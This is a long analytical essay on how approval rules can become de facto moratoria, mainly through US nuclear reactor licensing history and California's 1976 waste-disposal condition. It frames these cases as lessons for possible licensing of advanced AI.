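# De facto moratoria: technologies stalled by approval processes no applicant could pass

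## How an approval rule can stop a technology without banning it

Under a de facto moratorium, an activity is legal in principle but requires prior approval, which no applicant obtains for years, sometimes decades. New nuclear reactors in the United States, genetically modified crops in the European Union and clinical editing of the human germline (changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change) have each spent long periods in something close to this state.

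Those histories are relevant to artificial intelligence. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, recounts in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. A licence could require proof that a system will not pursue aims its developers never intended. If nobody yet knew how to supply that proof, the requirement could stop development. Whether it did, and for how long, would depend on how approval processes come to stall and what gets them moving again.

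### Bans, moratoria and approval processes

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl 2016) describes a range of rules, from exemptions, where nobody needs permission, to prohibitions, where nobody can get it. Permits fall in between. Some cover a whole class of activity, and anyone may go ahead unless the agency withdraws its approval. Others go to one applicant at a time, and the activity stays forbidden until the agency approves it. An approval process is a rule of this case-by-case kind.

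An approval process, unlike a ban, lets people apply for permission. It sets out what applicants must show, and those who show it can expect approval. Most such processes do approve applicants. The English Parliament began licensing alehouses in 1552 without banning beer, and the Federal Communications Commission, by Wheeler's count, oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Licensing rules therefore don't usually work as bans, and the puzzle is why a few do.

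A moratorium is a declared pause, normally with a time limit or conditions. In 2019, Eric Lander and colleagues called in *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical germline editing, which they distinguished from a permanent ban. Nations would commit to approving no clinical uses for a fixed period, and none after that until certain conditions were met.

A de facto moratorium has the same effect as a declared one, but it has no text to repeal and no expiry date. A World Trade Organization panel applied the term in 2006 to Europe's handling of genetically modified crops. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the panel called the halt "general" because it covered every pending application and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel also classed the halt as procedural because it was a decision to delay rulings on the crops, not a finding that they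 were unsafe.

### What changes when the applicant must prove the case

A company may ordinarily sell a product until somebody shows that it does harm. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of European Union policy, consumers and their associations must normally demonstrate the danger. The summary lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions. Under the same policy, authorities may require producers in other fields to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case.

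The burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply the evidence, matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. On the same evidence, such a product goes on sale if objectors must prove it harmful, but stays off the market if the applicant must prove it safe. Under the second rule, a regulator can refuse approval simply because evidence is missing, and the applicant has to pay to produce it.

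*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto, where the test results inform the decision. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.) According to the paper, the main cost is the experiments that come before the decision. An applicant therefore pays most of a large cost before learning whether there will be any revenue.

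Drug companies can meet this burden because they know what kind of evidence would answer regulators' questions. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and toxicologists have established measurements and statistics for assessing that risk. According to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators know where to look for most, though perhaps not all, of what could go wrong. Without agreed measurements, the procedure would look the same on paper, but applicants would not know what evidence would be enough.

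Some critics object to the flipped default itself. The legal scholar Richard Epstein called the permit power "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power within a legal system". In their longer article of the same title (2014), Biber and Ruhl concede to Epstein that the power is vast and ripe for abuse, but call most of his critique a caricature, since agencies can avoid many of the abuses by issuing permits for whole classes of activity. That reply works for small, familiar risks but is weaker for a new and potentially dangerous technology, where agencies have the strongest reasons to insist on case-by-case review.

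### Four ways the process stalls

An approval process becomes a de facto moratorium when it contains an *impassable condition*, meaning a requirement that no applicant can meet with the evidence or consents available at the time. This commonly happens in four ways.

The simplest way for an approval rule to stop a technology is to set a criterion that available evidence cannot meet. Several American states, starting with California in 1976, made new reactors wait until there was a proven way to dispose of nuclear waste, which no electricity company could provide, however competent, honest or rich it was.

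Requirements can also keep changing while the applicant works. In the 1970s and 1980s, American utilities had to rework nuclear plants already under construction as the federal regulator issued new safety rules. This can happen even when each rule is reasonable, because agencies tend to add safety requirements and seldom remove them, a pattern known as the *regulatory ratchet*. A design that met the rules when the applicant filed can therefore fail them by the time it is reviewed.

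An approval rule can also stop a technology when the authority does not decide on applications or is not allowed to accept them. European governments left crop applications pending from 1998, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from accepting applications for trials that would edit human embryos. The quality of the evidence is irrelevant in these cases because no one rules on it.

Lastly, a third party may refuse a necessary consent. A vaccine maker needs an ethics board's agreement to run a challenge trial, which deliberately infects volunteers, and the first such trial for covid came only after several vaccines had been approved by the ordinary route. This example comes from *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 AI Impacts essay in which Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from his colleague Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of challenge trials, nuclear power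 and geoengineering.

Although these mechanisms can combine, they call for different remedies. Better science might satisfy a demanding criterion, for example, but it will not make an official review an application they refuse to consider.

### When the missing evidence could come only from the refused trial

Evidence of safety mostly comes from use, or from trials that resemble use. So an authority that refuses to allow trials until it has seen evidence of safety may be asking for evidence that only the trials could produce.

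Geoengineering is the clearest case. The term covers schemes to cool the planet deliberately, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost about a thousand times smaller. Opponents of experiments argue, among other things, that nobody has shown the technique to be safe. But nobody has shown it to be safe because opponents have blocked the research, even at small scale. There is some evidence that interest was never the limiting factor: after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. (Papers are not field experiments, of course, and small advocacy groups have gone on stopping those.)

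Drug regulation avoids this circular demand for evidence by dividing testing into small steps. A company tests a molecule on animals, then for basic toxicity in healthy people, then for safety and efficacy in patients. At each stage, regulators require only evidence that the previous stage could generate. This approach fails if objectors refuse even the smallest step, or if no small step exists. Clinical germline editing has almost no small step, because the first birth from an edited embryo is already a full trial on a person.

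A milder version of the circle operates through cost and experience. In the early years of nuclear power, reactors became cheaper by a roughly constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. According to AI Impacts, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants from around 1970, so engineers learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. The slower progress on safety helped sustain the safety concerns that had contributed to the stall.

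If a trial could itself cause the feared harm, a regulator can sensibly demand proof of safety first, even though no applicant can provide it. Waiting does not help, because the missing evidence can come only from the trial, and an applicant who returns ten years later will still lack it.

### Why regulators fear one mistake more than the other

A regulator can err by approving something harmful or by refusing something good. Korzekwa observes that only the first mistake gets regulators into trouble. They receive little credit when a product they approved goes well, and nobody holds them accountable for rejecting a good one.

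For an official, refusing a product is safer than approving it, whether or not the product is any good, and asking for one more study is safer still. People injured by an approved product know who they are and can sue, testify and talk to newspapers, but most of the people a refused product would have helped never find out. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a companion table of cases, calls this "asymmetric justice" and cites it as the reason ethics boards slow medical research.

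Korzekwa says that his essay sounds more confident than he is. It rests on three case studies, and he does not know whether anyone designed the asymmetry or whether it arose from ordinary politics. There is also a decent argument for having some asymmetry. Companies profit from approval, so they are biased towards it, and Carpenter and Ezell note that a regulator with a higher bar than the company's own induces more testing than the company would otherwise do. Still, the asymmetry does explain how a stall can persist with hardly anyone defending it, since it continues until an official signs something to end it.

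### Why an empty queue proves little

Companies anticipate all of this before they file anything. Consider an example with invented numbers. A company has a product that would earn $1 billion if the regulator approved it. Applying, trials included, costs $50 million. A company that cares about expected profit applies only if

chance of approval × payoff > cost of applying.

The company breaks even at a 5% chance of approval, which is the $50 million cost divided by the $1 billion payoff. At 6% it expects to gain $10 million, and at 4% it expects to lose $10 million. A company facing this cost and payoff therefore does not apply if its chance is below 5%.

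The payoff and the chances are made up, but the cost is realistic for medicines. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) cites an estimate that the median pivotal trial, the kind used to decide whether a drug is approved, costs $48 million, and that the middle half of these trials cost between $20 million and $102 million.

Each mechanism described above changes a number in the inequality. If changing requirements force the company to do its work twice, the cost becomes $100 million and the break-even chance 10%. If the authority takes ten years to decide, and the company discounts future money at 7% a year, the $1 billion is worth about $508 million today, which also raises the break-even chance to nearly 10%. If no applicant can meet the condition, the chance of approval is zero and no payoff is large enough to justify applying.

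An applicant that has already spent most of the money has more reason to continue. If approval is worth $1 billion, a company that has spent $40 million of its $50 million has only $10 million left to risk, so it should continue as long as its chance of approval is above 1%. A stall therefore tends to deter newcomers first while older applicants stay, and the number of pending applications can remain high for some time after new companies have stopped applying.

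Economists and statisticians have modeled the decision to apply for approval, and some of their work shows that deterrence can be useful. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine companies that know whether their drug works and can pay $10 million for a trial. The trial passes 80% of effective drugs and, by chance, 5% of useless ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the owner of a useless drug expects to lose $5 million and does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same owner expects to make $40 million by running it. If there are then twenty useless drugs for every effective one and all are tested, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. Cutting the pass rate for useless drugs to 0.5% makes testing them unprofitable again. Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, similarly wrote in a 2013 working paper that an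 agency can choose its approval rate partly for its effect on who applies.

A drug trial works as a screen only because it can tell good drugs from bad ones. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) describe two ways a good product can fail to reach the market. The regulator may reject it, or its owner may never submit it. In their model, a stricter standard lets through fewer bad products but also discourages some good ones, a particular concern where revenue is low relative to cost, as with drugs for rare diseases. A condition that no applicant can meet is the extreme case. It deters good and bad applicants alike because neither can be approved, so it does not help the regulator tell them apart.

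The deterrent also falls unevenly. Biber and Ruhl observe that much of the cost of getting a permit is fixed, so it burdens small firms most, while a firm that already holds a permit can usually renew it cheaply. Carpenter and Ting's model in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) shows that mistaken rejections of good products concentrate among smaller firms when the testing period is short.

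An empty application queue does not show that demand is absent. If thirty companies wanted to sell a product but each put its chance of approval at 4%, they might all decide not to apply, and the register would look the same as if nobody wanted the product. An empty queue also does not show that the rule deterred applicants. Nuclear power is uncompetitive in many markets at present costs, which may explain some of the years without applications. Better clues are whether companies apply in other countries, abandon projects halfway, or apply soon after the rule changes.

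Understanding a particular stall requires answering four questions. What did the applicant have to show, and could anyone have shown it with the evidence of the time? Who decided, and did anyone else also have to consent? Did anyone apply, and if not, what chance of approval could a potential applicant reasonably have expected? How did the stall end? A stall can end when an applicant meets the condition, lawmakers or regulators rewrite it, a court or trade tribunal rules against it, a new approval path opens beside the old one, or the activity moves to another country.

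## Reactor licensing in the United States before and after Three Mile Island, 1971 to 1990

In the United States, applications to build nuclear reactors stopped before approvals did. The federal regulator issued 46 construction permits between 1975 and 1978, and it licensed 49 finished reactors between 1980 and 1990. But utilities stopped applying to build new ones after 1978, and the regulator authorized no new construction from 1980 until 2012.

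Utilities cancelled more reactors than they ordered in both 1975 and 1976, so the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cannot fully explain the industry's decline. Reactors did become far more expensive after the accident, and a common explanation for the decline is that the accident led to safety rules that made them unaffordable.

### Two permissions for one reactor

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Congress split the agency in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing the following January. Under both agencies, a utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it.

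*Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes the steps in licensing a reactor. To get a construction permit, the utility first filed a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and information for an antitrust review. NRC staff asked several hundred questions in two rounds and wrote their own evaluation. A committee of 15 nuclear experts gave its opinion, and a three-member licensing board held public hearings, where local opponents could testify, before deciding on the permit. Years later, when the reactor was nearly built, the utility filed a final safety analysis and applied for an operating licence, which certified that the reactor matched the plan and was safe to run.

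According to Ehrlich, engineers had designed only 30 to 35% of a reactor when the NRC reviewed it for a construction permit. They designed the rest, and the agency approved it, during construction. The NRC could also order changes to parts it had already approved, a practice called backfitting, if the change would bring "substantial additional protection". A utility could therefore have to tear out work it had built to an approved design.

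Regulators often had good reasons for changing the rules. In March 1975, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cable insulation. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. The fire rules that followed cost about $1 million per reactor. Reactor size was also increasing faster than operating experience. Average capacity rose from 604 megawatts for reactors completed in 1970 to 901 megawatts for those completed in 1976.

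Utilities mostly borrowed the money to build reactors. By the late 1970s a large reactor generally cost more than $1.2 billion, and Ehrlich estimated that a month's delay during construction cost $10.6 million. A utility learned whether it would be allowed to operate a reactor only after spending nearly all the money needed to build it. By then it had good reason to continue, whereas a utility that had not yet started building could order a coal plant instead.

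### Rules for an accident nobody could exclude

No applicant could have proved that a reactor would never melt down. A senior AEC official told Congress this in 1967, according to the NRC's history of nuclear regulation. The AEC relied instead on backup equipment, pessimistic assumptions and engineering judgment.

Tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971 raised doubts about that approach. Researchers were studying emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. They heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the new water from reaching the core, and it ran out through the same break.

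The model differed from a real reactor in size and layout, so the result did not show that real systems would fail. But the AEC had no better experiment to counter it. The agency had planned a proper test reactor since the early 1960s but had let the project fall behind schedule, partly because the agency diverted safety money to another kind of reactor.

In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission issued interim criteria that limited how much heat a reactor could generate, rather than refusing all permits until somebody ran the proper test. Some plants would have to run at lower power as a result. The commission's director of regulation said it was impossible "to guarantee absolute safety". Public hearings on the criteria then took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and the final rule made small but important revisions.

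The AEC replaced a question about meltdowns that nobody could answer with a limit that utilities could meet, so federal licensing had no impassable condition on meltdowns. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the limit was too vague to mean much, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared their reservations. Utilities could still get permits, but they could not rely on the requirements staying the same.

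### The halt around the Calvert Cliffs ruling

Environmental law caused the first general halt in reactor licensing. The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission, which feared delays, complied as narrowly as it could. It planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental effects only if someone raised them at the hearing.

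Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, had taken the AEC to court in November 1970. The AEC had granted the plant's construction permit before the new law existed. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1971), the petitioners wanted the agency to consider suspending construction until it had completed a full review. The D.C. Circuit decided the case, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), on 23 July 1971. The judges said that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made a mockery of it.

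The AEC did not appeal the ruling. It now had to weigh each reactor's costs and benefits against alternatives, including other fuels and other sites, even for reactors already in the queue. Resources for the Future, a research institute, counted 65 pending applications for 97 reactors at the time.

Reactor licensing had evidently slowed before the ruling, while the AEC was still working out what the new law required, and the ruling prolonged the halt. Writers on the subject tend to blame the ruling for the whole halt. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* says that it forced the AEC to stop all licensing for eighteen months. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, gives a 17-month halt in "major licensing actions" that ended in May 1972, which puts its start in December 1970, about seven months before the ruling. The halt was not quite total, since the NRC's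 later tally shows four construction permits and two full-power operating licences for 1971.

Construction mostly continued. In November 1971 the AEC allowed it to proceed even at Calvert Cliffs itself, reasoning that further work would do little environmental harm and that stopping would be very expensive.

The halt ended because the AEC and the utilities completed the required environmental statements, which were laborious but which people knew how to write. Engineering firms had expected environmental reviews to add two years to each project. By 1973, according to the AEC report that Davis quotes, the average review for a construction permit took less than ten months. The AEC issued 14 construction permits that year and 23 in 1974, matching its record.

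According to Ehrlich's figures, the average wait for a construction permit rose from 10 months for permits issued in 1967 to 21 months in 1971 and 35 months in 1972. It then shortened somewhat before reaching 39 months in 1977.

### Orders fell before the accident

Utilities ordered more than 30 reactors in 1967, when demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years. Orders dipped at the end of the decade and returned to about 30 a year from 1972 to 1974. Then oil prices jumped, customers used less electricity than utilities had forecast, and cancellations overtook new orders, which stopped after 1978.

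The table sets this history beside the permits and licences in the NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*.

| Period | Construction permits | Full-power operating licences | New orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 59 | 12 | Over 30 in 1967, fewer by 1970 |
| 1971–1972 | 12 | 8 | About 30 in 1972 |
| 1973–1974 | 37 | 30 | About 30 a year |
| 1975–1978 | 46 | 17 | Fewer than cancellations in 1975 and 1976; last order in 1978 |
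| 1979 | 2 | 0 | None |
| 1980–1990 | 0 | 49 | None |

Construction permits lagged behind orders by two or three years, so many of the permits issued from 1975 to 1978 went to reactors that utilities had ordered when conditions were more favorable. In November 1978, four months before the accident, the United States had 70 reactors operating and 90 under construction, with another 34 awaiting construction permits. The NRC issued only two more permits after 1978, so nearly all of those 34 reactors never received one.

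Utilities cancelled reactors both before and after the accident, some while waiting for permits and others after receiving them. The NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* shows that a Wisconsin utility dropped one of its two planned Haven reactors in 1978 and the other in 1980, each while its permit was still pending. A New Jersey utility cancelled a second reactor at Hope Creek in 1981 although it already held the construction permit. By 1996 the AEC and the NRC had issued 177 construction permits but only 132 full-power licences, so about a quarter of the permits had not led to a reactor licensed to run at full power.

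Sources disagree by a year about when the last construction began. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports no starts between 1977 and 2013. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger's case study of nuclear power, gives 1978 as the last year in which anyone began a reactor that was later built. Neither defines a start, which probably accounts for the difference. Utilities could prepare a site under a limited authorization before receiving a permit, and some held a permit without scheduling any work. The NRC issued its last permits in 1979, so counting permits would give a third date.

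### The accident and the regulator's response

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island's second reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room instruments did not make the leak clear. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut it to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

The containment building at Three Mile Island held during the accident, and according to the NRC history, fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. But about 144,000 people had left the area over five days, and one poll found for the first time that more people opposed building new reactors than supported it.

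The accident also undermined the regulator's confidence in its own methods. Engineers had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe, but this one began with a minor fault that the operators made much worse. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together. Two months before the accident, the NRC had withdrawn its full endorsement of the summary of the Rasmussen report, a study of accident probabilities that found the risks of nuclear power very small.

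The NRC stopped granting operating licences. In February 1980 it began allowing fuel loading and low-power testing again, and in August it issued the first full-power licence since the accident, to the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia. The whole interruption lasted about 17 months. Licensing did not return to normal at once, because the NRC kept much of its staff on safety reviews after lifting the moratorium, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1981) noted. But over the following nine years the agency gave full-power licences to more than 40 other reactors.

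For those reactors, the more lasting change was in the NRC's requirements. *Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on New Nuclear* (Vondracek, 2020) lists new or modified requirements for fire protection, piping, the water supply to the steam generators, isolation of the containment building and automatic shutdown. The NRC also tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and required plans for evacuating the surrounding population. Builders had to make the physical changes to reactors that were in some cases nearly complete.

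Estimates of what this cost vary enormously. Vondracek cites a 1982 figure from the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, of $14 million per reactor for changes associated with the accident. That is only about 1% of the price of a large new reactor at the time. (She also gives an industry total of about $5 billion, but at $14 million each that would take more than 350 reactors, and the country had about 160 operating or under construction.)

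Pielke, by contrast, cites a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering and colleagues of reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and later entered service. The median cost of these reactors was 2.8 times that of earlier ones. Pielke attributes the increase to physical rework rather than financing.

The two figures need not conflict. An audit in 1982 could not count changes that builders had yet to make, and a list of new equipment may leave out the idle crews, redesign and repeated inspections that come with it. But the 2.8 figure includes some cost that would have come without Three Mile Island, because it compares later reactors with earlier ones and costs had been rising throughout the 1970s. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* (Davis, 2018) reports that the AEC was already listing backfitting among the causes of higher costs in 1971, along with late deliveries,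 scarce skilled labor, licensing delays and inflation.

Comparisons over a longer period show larger increases. AI Impacts says that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, but it does not say whether the cost figure is adjusted for inflation or for the larger size of the later plants. Both adjustments make a large difference. Yankee Rowe, a small Massachusetts plant that opened in 1960, cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts. Seabrook in New Hampshire, which received its operating licence in 1990, cost over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts. Seabrook's total cost was more than 150 times Yankee Rowe's, but its cost per megawatt was about 23 times as high, and thirty years of inflation account for part of that difference.

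### Whether regulation or economics stopped the orders

In Heninger's account, opponents of nuclear power could not defeat it nationally, even after the accident, but the NRC kept adding stricter rules and changing them during construction until utilities stopped building. He calls the result "almost a de facto moratorium". He draws on Jason Crawford's review of Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, which claims that under better regulation reactors could produce electricity for as little as $30 per megawatt-hour, against $50 for coal. Heninger leaves open whether the NRC simply had poor incentives or activists deliberately used regulation to slow the technology down.

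The argument that regulation delayed nuclear plants predates the Three Mile Island accident. In 1978 the Carter administration proposed a bill to speed up licensing. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)*, a briefing on the bill, said that a nuclear plant took twelve to fifteen years to build and that regulation accounted for the overwhelming majority of that time.

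Ehrlich tested the claim for Congress and got a very different answer. He took the 84 reactors under active construction in August 1977 and compared each utility's original date for loading fuel with its latest one. The average delay was 26 months. He then classified the delays by cause, telephoning the utility or the NRC where the records were unclear.

| Cause of delay | Average months per reactor | Share of all delay |
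|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Difficulty raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Government, including the NRC, courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Problems managing the project | 4.7 | 18% |
| Labor | 1.0 | 4% |
| Materials | 1.0 | 4% |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% |

The NRC accounted for no more than two of the 26 months. Some of the other government delay had nothing to do with safety. In 1976, for example, Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction, and the utility that owned the two Callaway reactors deferred them because it could no longer finance them. In the autumn of 1974 alone, utilities postponed at least 19 reactors because they could not raise the money.

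These figures count against the strong version of the regulatory account, but they have limits, some of which Ehrlich points out himself. The causes overlap, because lenders may hesitate when they fear the rules will change. He also measured delay against the utility's own target. If a utility expected strict rules and allowed ten years instead of six, the extra four years would not appear as delay. His method therefore explains why reactors missed their schedules better than why the schedules had become so long. His data also end before Three Mile Island, so they cannot show the effects of the rules in the 1980s.

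He found that regulation was a more important cause of delay before construction began. In a sample of 24 projects, construction permits took an average of ten months longer than the NRC's 21-month target, mostly because of unresolved questions about safety and the environment. He estimated that legislation could address about a third of all delay in licensing and construction combined. Carter's bill, if fully implemented, would have cut the cost of a nuclear plant by about 9%. Congress did not pass it, partly because it left construction problems, supply shortages and bureaucratic inefficiency largely unaddressed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter.

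Regulatory and economic problems also made each other worse. A utility had to forecast electricity demand for the year a plant would open, and a longer wait made this harder. If a utility forecast growth of 7% a year, roughly the rate at which demand doubles in a decade, and actual growth was 3%, demand would be about 20% below the forecast after six years and 34% below after eleven. Reactors took six or seven years from planning to operation in the late 1960s and ten or eleven by 1979, so slower licensing and construction left utilities more exposed to the slowdown in demand growth.

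Inflation and shortages of skilled workers affected reactors more than coal plants because reactors took longer to build. The AEC estimated in 1973 that a reactor took seven and a half years and a comparable coal or oil plant about six. High interest rates made the extra time more expensive. Pielke calculates that at 7% a year, each extra year adds about $700 million to a $10 billion project.

Evidence from abroad gives the regulatory account some support. The oil crisis of 1973 affected France too, but the French government responded by building enough reactors to supply most of the country's electricity. Reactor construction could evidently continue after an oil shock followed by weaker demand. AI Impacts reports that construction costs rose in most countries after 1970, that regulation probably raised them most in the United States, and that South Korea's costs are now about a quarter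 of America's. But these countries differed in more than licensing. The French program was national policy, announced without a parliamentary debate, while American utilities were separate companies that bought different designs and had to persuade lenders.

Vondracek and a colleague interviewed 15 people in the American industry, who gave a similarly mixed account. She concluded that regulation was a major reason the United States fell behind other countries, but not the only significant one. She also cites the lack of standard designs, uneven local support, the loss of construction experience and the absence of a national directive. An NRC historian told her that the break-up of the AEC had mattered more than Three Mile Island, because it replaced an agency that wanted reactors built with one whose job was to oversee them.

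None of these sources estimates how much of the overall stall was due to licensing, and the share probably differs by period. Licensing looks like a secondary cause of the collapse in orders in the mid-1970s. Regulators were still granting permits steadily, and utilities were postponing reactors chiefly because of weak demand and financial problems. Ehrlich's 9% saving would not have justified building a plant whose electricity wasn't needed.

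Licensing contributed more to the lack of new reactor orders after 1979. Reactors then under construction became much more expensive, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its design requirements, and utilities considering new orders could see this. OTA, the technology-assessment office of the US Congress, called nuclear power an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider". By the late 1980s, according to the NRC's own history, the complexity of licensing seemed to be a major deterrent. But the World Nuclear Association attributes the long absence of new construction largely to cheaper gas-fired power and the record of construction delays, so easier licensing might not have brought the orders back.

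By the strict definition, this was a de facto moratorium only during the two interruptions of about 17 months each, when utilities had applied and the regulator was not deciding. For the rest of the 1980s, the NRC had no new applications to refuse. Many utilities had abandoned reactors after paying to apply, which suggests that the remaining cost, or what it might rise to, had come to exceed what the reactors would earn.

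### Shoreham and Seabrook

At Shoreham on Long Island, the obstacle was a third party's refusal to cooperate. The Long Island Lighting Company had received its construction permit in 1973, six years before Three Mile Island. After the accident, the NRC adopted a rule that required every utility, including those with reactors already under construction, to work with state and local authorities on a plan for evacuating the area within ten miles of its plant.

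The NRC had no power to make a state cooperate in emergency planning. When it wrote the rule, it knew that a state could try to block a plant by staying away, but it assumed that states would take part. New York refused to join in the planning or the drills. Governor Mario Cuomo and other officials said that evacuating Long Island after a major accident would be impossible. The plant's supporters replied, correctly, that the rule did not require evacuating the whole island, but the state did not change its position.

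Shoreham's owner needed New York State's cooperation, which it could not secure by improving the reactor. The NRC granted the plant a licence to run at low power, but the company eventually agreed in a settlement with the state never to operate it, in return for concessions.

Seabrook came close to the same end. The plant is in New Hampshire, which cooperated, but part of its ten-mile zone lies in Massachusetts. Its governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to take part in the planning, largely because of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, and the state argued that nobody could evacuate the crowded beaches near the plant in time.

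In 1988 the NRC changed its rule in response to both disputes. It now assumed that state and local governments would do their best to protect people in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. If they refused to help with planning, the agency would judge a plan the utility had written alone. Seabrook got its operating licence on that basis in 1990, 17 years after its owners applied for a construction permit.

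## Laws that made new reactors wait for proven waste disposal, 1976 to 2026

The NRC ended the Seabrook dispute by rewriting its own rule, but it could not rewrite state laws that made new reactors wait until someone had shown how to dispose of nuclear waste permanently. California passed one of these laws in 1976, and it was still in force in 2026. These state laws are the closest precedent for an AI licence that requires proof nobody yet knows how to supply.

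Sweden passed a similar law in 1977. Its wording was, if anything, stricter, yet new Swedish reactors were loading fuel by 1980. The outcomes differed mostly because of what officials would accept as proof and who could provide it.

### California's condition

Used reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. American utilities expected to send it away for reprocessing, which recovers the reusable material, so they built pools beside their reactors for short-term storage. Reprocessing never became routine, and the pools began to fill. By 1983 the country had about 8,000 metric tons of used fuel, and government studies warned that some reactors might have to close for lack of storage space.

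Rhode Island restricted new nuclear plants in 1974 and California in 1976, and twelve more states followed, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium* (2026). Some states banned construction outright, some required a vote of the legislature or the public, and others, including California, halted construction until the country had a permanent solution for nuclear waste.

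In California, a state energy commission must certify any new power plant. A 1976 law, quoted in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, forbids the commission to certify a reactor until it finds that "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. Disposal has to be permanent, so bigger storage pools would not count.

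The legislature could still overturn a favorable finding. The commission must report the finding to the legislature, and either house then has 100 legislative days to reject it. If the commission stands by its finding, the legislature has another 100 days to void it by statute.

A utility could not have met this condition even by designing a good repository, because Congress had made the federal Department of Energy responsible for building one. California's law combined two of the ways an approval process can stall, since it required evidence that did not exist and that only a third party could produce.

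The law exempted four reactors already under construction, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre, so its waste-disposal condition applied only to plants that nobody had started building.

There is fairly good evidence that it deterred some of those. Planning and building a nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before notifying the state that it meant to apply. In 1980 a federal district court found that the law, together with the commission's failure to make the required findings, made further investment "an unreasonable risk". It also found that the utilities would revive their plans if the courts struck down this condition and some related ones. An engineer who had lost his job when a utility abandoned a proposed plant brought his own lawsuit.

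The waste condition was probably not the only thing keeping the utilities from building in California. They had an obvious reason to tell a court that the law had stopped them, and they also told the Supreme Court that they would not try to build in the state again until the courts had struck down most of its certification system.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and the utilities argued that the federal government had taken over nuclear regulation entirely. The district court agreed, but an appeals court did not, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, for seven of the nine justices,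 and the other two agreed with the result.

White first rejected California's broadest argument, that a state may refuse all new reactors until the federal government has satisfied the state's safety concerns. He held that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, apart from a few limited powers it had expressly given to the states. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and whether it was worth the money. California's law could stand only if it had a purpose related to need or cost.

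The state said the law's purpose was economic. If a reactor's pool filled up and the fuel had nowhere to go, the reactor might have to shut down, and the cost of dealing with the fuel could rise unpredictably. The legislative committee that proposed the law had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related".

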